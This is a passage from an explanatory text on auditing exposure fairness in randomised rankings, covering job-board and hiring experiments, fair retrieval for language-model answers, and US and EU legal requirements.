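An audit that uses the wrong attention model can misjudge how exposure is split between groups. Suppose a site ranks candidates from groups A and B in the order A B B A in 70% of searches and B B A A in the rest. With logarithmic weights, both groups get the same exposure. If employers contact only the first candidate, group A gets 2.3 times as much exposure as group B. If the page shows only two candidates and the logarithmic weights still apply, group A gets 0.75 times as much. An auditor without measured weights should name two or three plausible sets in advance and report results for each.

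An audit should also report how much exposure varies within each group, because groups with equal means can still have large differences between members. For example, it could give the share of members who get less than three quarters of their own target exposure.

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model retrieved documents and asked it which of two people, a man and a woman, fits a description that fits both. The gap is the share of answers that name only the man minus the share that name only the woman. It averaged −0.0004 over nine topics, but its average size, ignoring sign, was 0.0175, because the system favoured men on some topics, such as actors and filmmakers, and women on others, such as human rights.

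Averaging absolute gaps counts random error as unfairness. Even if every topic were perfectly fair, a standard error of 0.02 in each estimate would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.016. Park and colleagues limit this risk by using only topics where the direction of the gap was reproducible. In an audit, the clearest solution is to list the signed gap for each category with its confidence interval.

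### When the people searching belong to the groups

Cancelling gaps can also harm the people who use a ranking. On a job board, women and men search and the site ranks job offers for them. Taturyan and colleagues measure how well the ranking serves a user by the exposure it gives to the offers that interest them, divided by the most exposure those offers could get. Utility parity requires the same average for women and men. Conditional utility parity requires it in every category of offers:

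U(women, category a) = U(men, category a), for every category a

Here U includes only the exposure of offers in category a but still divides by the maximum for all offers that interest the user. The category utilities therefore add up to the overall utility, so parity in every category guarantees parity overall. The reverse is not true, because if women have a utility of 0.2 for managerial jobs and 0.4 for administrative jobs, and men have 0.4 and 0.2, both groups have a total of 0.6 even though they differ in each category.

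The definition is also equivalent to a kind of stability. If a share ξ of users are women, the average utility in a category is

U(men) + ξ · (U(women) − U(men))

This stays constant as ξ changes only if the gap is zero. In the example, if the share of women grew from 30% to 70%, the average utility for managerial jobs would fall from 0.34 to 0.26 with no change to the ranker.

Taturyan and colleagues simulated a job board with 8,000 users and 300 offers. Women and men had the same interests, but the training data randomly left out some of the women's interest in managerial jobs and some of the men's in administrative jobs. They then looked for the most useful mixture of several trained rankers and a uniform shuffle. Requiring only overall parity had no effect because the overall gap was already close to zero, even though women got worse results for managerial jobs as more data was missing.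 Requiring parity in every category removed these gaps by making the rankings more random, which lowered utility for both groups. When the researchers also required each category to keep at least 90% of its original utility, the method could no longer reduce the gaps and usually returned the original ranker.

The method did better on film ratings, where it had 19 rankers to mix. It narrowed the gap between women and men in all six genres and changed the utility of each genre by less than 10%. One competing method equalized utility for romance films by halving women's utility. The mixtures consisted mainly of fixed rankings, so the experiments do not test Plackett-Luce models. The definition can also classify different tastes as unfairness, because a group that cares less about a category gets less of its utility from that category. Taturyan and colleagues offer a variant that compares only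 users interested in the category.

### Does exposure change who gets hired?

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested this with 1,079 people recruited online, who acted as employers. Each saw lists of ten real profiles from the freelancing site TaskRabbit, with seven men and three women, and chose four people in order of preference. The order was TaskRabbit's own, random, or the output of LinkedIn's re-ranking method, which put the women at ranks 2, 4 and 6. The table shows the percentage of women among the choices:

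| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | Random | Re-ranked | All four choices: TaskRabbit | Random | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

Re-ranking raised women's share of first choices considerably, but their share of all four choices by only a few percentage points. A random order, which a Plackett-Luce model with equal scores produces, achieved at least half of the improvement in first choices.

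Women with the same exposure were chosen at very different rates depending on the profiles in the list. With logarithmic weights, the re-ranked women always had 31% of the exposure. For moving jobs, they got 61% of first choices in the list where their records were at least as good as the men's, 12% in a list where they had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and 8.5% in a list where hardly anyone had any experience. Sühr and colleagues also found that, with the same profile and rank, women were less likely to be chosen for moving jobs than for event staffing. Better positions therefore help, but they do not overcome employers' preferences about who should do a job.

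The experiment involved no real hiring, and all ten candidates fit on one screen. Position may matter more on a real site, where many employers never open the second page. The study also does not measure the effect of changing the order from one employer to the next.

There is little field evidence on how fairness methods affect outcomes. Sühr and colleagues note that LinkedIn's live test of its method measured business results, not whether outcomes became more equal. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a four-week experiment on a job-matching platform, but the experiment tested recommendations designed to retain users and did not compare them with a fairness method.

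That experiment randomly assigned recruiters to the old or the new system, but some job seekers appeared to recruiters in both groups. This overlap complicates any field test of exposure. If better exposure under a new ranker gets B1 hired, B1 also disappears from the lists of employers who still use the old one. Assigning whole regions or separate job markets to each ranker would give a cleaner comparison.

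### Objections to random rankings

Every randomly drawn ranking treats equal candidates unequally, but so does a fixed order, which favours the same person every time. A fixed order can also look more precise than it is. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) compares hiring rankings based on a single score with rankings that account for uncertainty. On a scale of overlap where identical lists score 1, the two scored 0.71 for a warehouse job but only 0.22 for a software developer and 0.23 for a payroll specialist. Who appears at the top of a fixed list can therefore be fairly arbitrary too.

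The objection is stronger for a single vacancy, because a candidate who loses the draw gains little from fairness on average. A site can require every list to meet group limits, and it can also tell candidates that it uses a lottery and what their chances are.

**The results change between visits**, so an employer who returns to the site may not find the candidate they saw yesterday. The site can prevent this by calculating each candidate's random number U from a code that combines the employer, the query and the candidate, instead of redrawing it each time. An employer who repeats a query then sees the same order, while other employers see different orders. When a new candidate joins, the others keep their numbers and their relative order. Fixing the numbers also stops employers from reloading the page until they get a list they like.

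The drawback is fewer independent draws. If one large employer makes half of all searches, a single draw determines half of the exposure. Changing the code every week or so reduces this problem.

**Some people get a bad list.** Ganguly (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, studies how much a single random re-ranking can change the quality of a list. The effect depends on how far the ranker moves items and where the relevant ones started. Suppose only one of ten results is relevant and it moves to a random other rank. Its reciprocal rank, which is 1 at the top and 1/5 at rank five, changes by 0.79 on average if it started at the top but by 0.18 if it started at rank five. (The printed formula leaves out a term and gives 0.67 and 0.16.)

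Ganguly's bound for DCG grows with the typical distance that items move. On rankings from a 2022 evaluation of fair search, it held for most lists and failed mainly for those whose quality changed the most. Those lists matter for this objection, so an auditor should measure them directly, for example by reporting the NDCG of the worst 5% of sampled rankings. If those rankings are too poor, the site can lower the temperature or exclude clearly unsuitable candidates from sampling.

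### Use in practice

LinkedIn's re-ranking is the best-documented fair-ranking system on a large site, and it orders candidates by fixed rules rather than random sampling. Ordinary recruitment software is often simpler. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes an agency with more than 160,000 CVs whose system shows recruiters the highest-scoring candidates.

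Ganguly calls Plackett-Luce the most widely adopted approach to stochastic ranking, but this is truer of research than of live websites. Even in the 2022 evaluation, the three best systems randomised differently, using bandit algorithms, which try out options and learn from the results. Public evidence of a live site that uses a Plackett-Luce model to share exposure between demographic groups is hard to find.

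### Retrieval for language models

A newer use is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a search system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, drew the documents with a Plackett-Luce model so that equally useful ones would get equal chances. They assumed that a language model attends equally to the first five documents and not at all to the rest. Under this assumption, a document's exposure is its chance of being among the first five.

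Researchers tested 12 combinations of retrieval systems and language models on seven tasks, sampling 100 rankings per query. They measured a document's usefulness by checking whether the model's answer improved when the model received only that document. Moderate randomness usually left answer quality unchanged and sometimes improved it, perhaps because the new selection dropped distracting documents or added useful ones. Almost uniform sampling made answers worse; in one text-generation task, the best system's score fell from 0.449 to about 0.30.

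Fairer retrieval generally led the models to draw on their sources more evenly, but when only a few documents were useful, the models relied on those, which made exposure unequal again. The study compared individual documents rather than demographic groups.

In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) measured how Plackett-Luce sampling affected women's exposure in a small study of Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. Women received 12.5% of the exposure with ordinary retrieval and 9.4% with sampling, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding randomness does not correct scores that favour men. A version that adjusted the probabilities during each draw raised women's share to 52%, but the share of people in the answers who were correctly cited from the documents fell from 86.5% to 61%. These figures are rough because each method had only 80 trials.

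Equal exposure in retrieval also does not always lead to equal treatment in the answer. In one of Park and colleagues' two datasets, the retrieval system found the woman's article more often than the man's on eight of nine topics, but the answers favoured the man on four. They therefore trained the reranker, which chooses the documents the language model receives, on the model's answers. Training it separately for each topic reduced the average absolute gap by 51% on that dataset and 40% on the other, while accuracy stayed about the same.

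In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) examined whether questions about a group get better answers when the group's documents have more exposure. The correlation was positive in some tests and negative in others. Each correlation was calculated across only four groups, defined by features such as an article's popularity or age, so the result mostly shows that more exposure doesn't guarantee better answers.

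### Legal requirements

Laws affect whether a site may measure exposure by group and whether it may use group membership in the ranking. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treated a ranker as such a test, adding a constant to one group's scores would be hard to defend. Using group labels only in the training penalty may be easier to justify, because the finished model applies the same formula to everyone, but this is not settled.

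New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring decisions. For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each sex and ethnic group that scores above the median. The result can differ greatly from a comparison of exposure. In our example, both A candidates and neither of the B candidates score above the median, so the ratio of B's share to A's is zero, although group B gets 84% as much exposure as group A. The ratio would still be zero with the score gap of 0.043 that the merit target requires.

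The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for bias and, under strict conditions, may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so. Gender is not a specially protected category in EU data protection law, so it is easier to collect, although the ordinary rules still apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk obligations, so a company that relies on them would need to check which dates now apply.

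The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also assess whether their systems put fundamental rights at risk, including the right to non-discrimination. The Act does not specify how much exposure each group should get.
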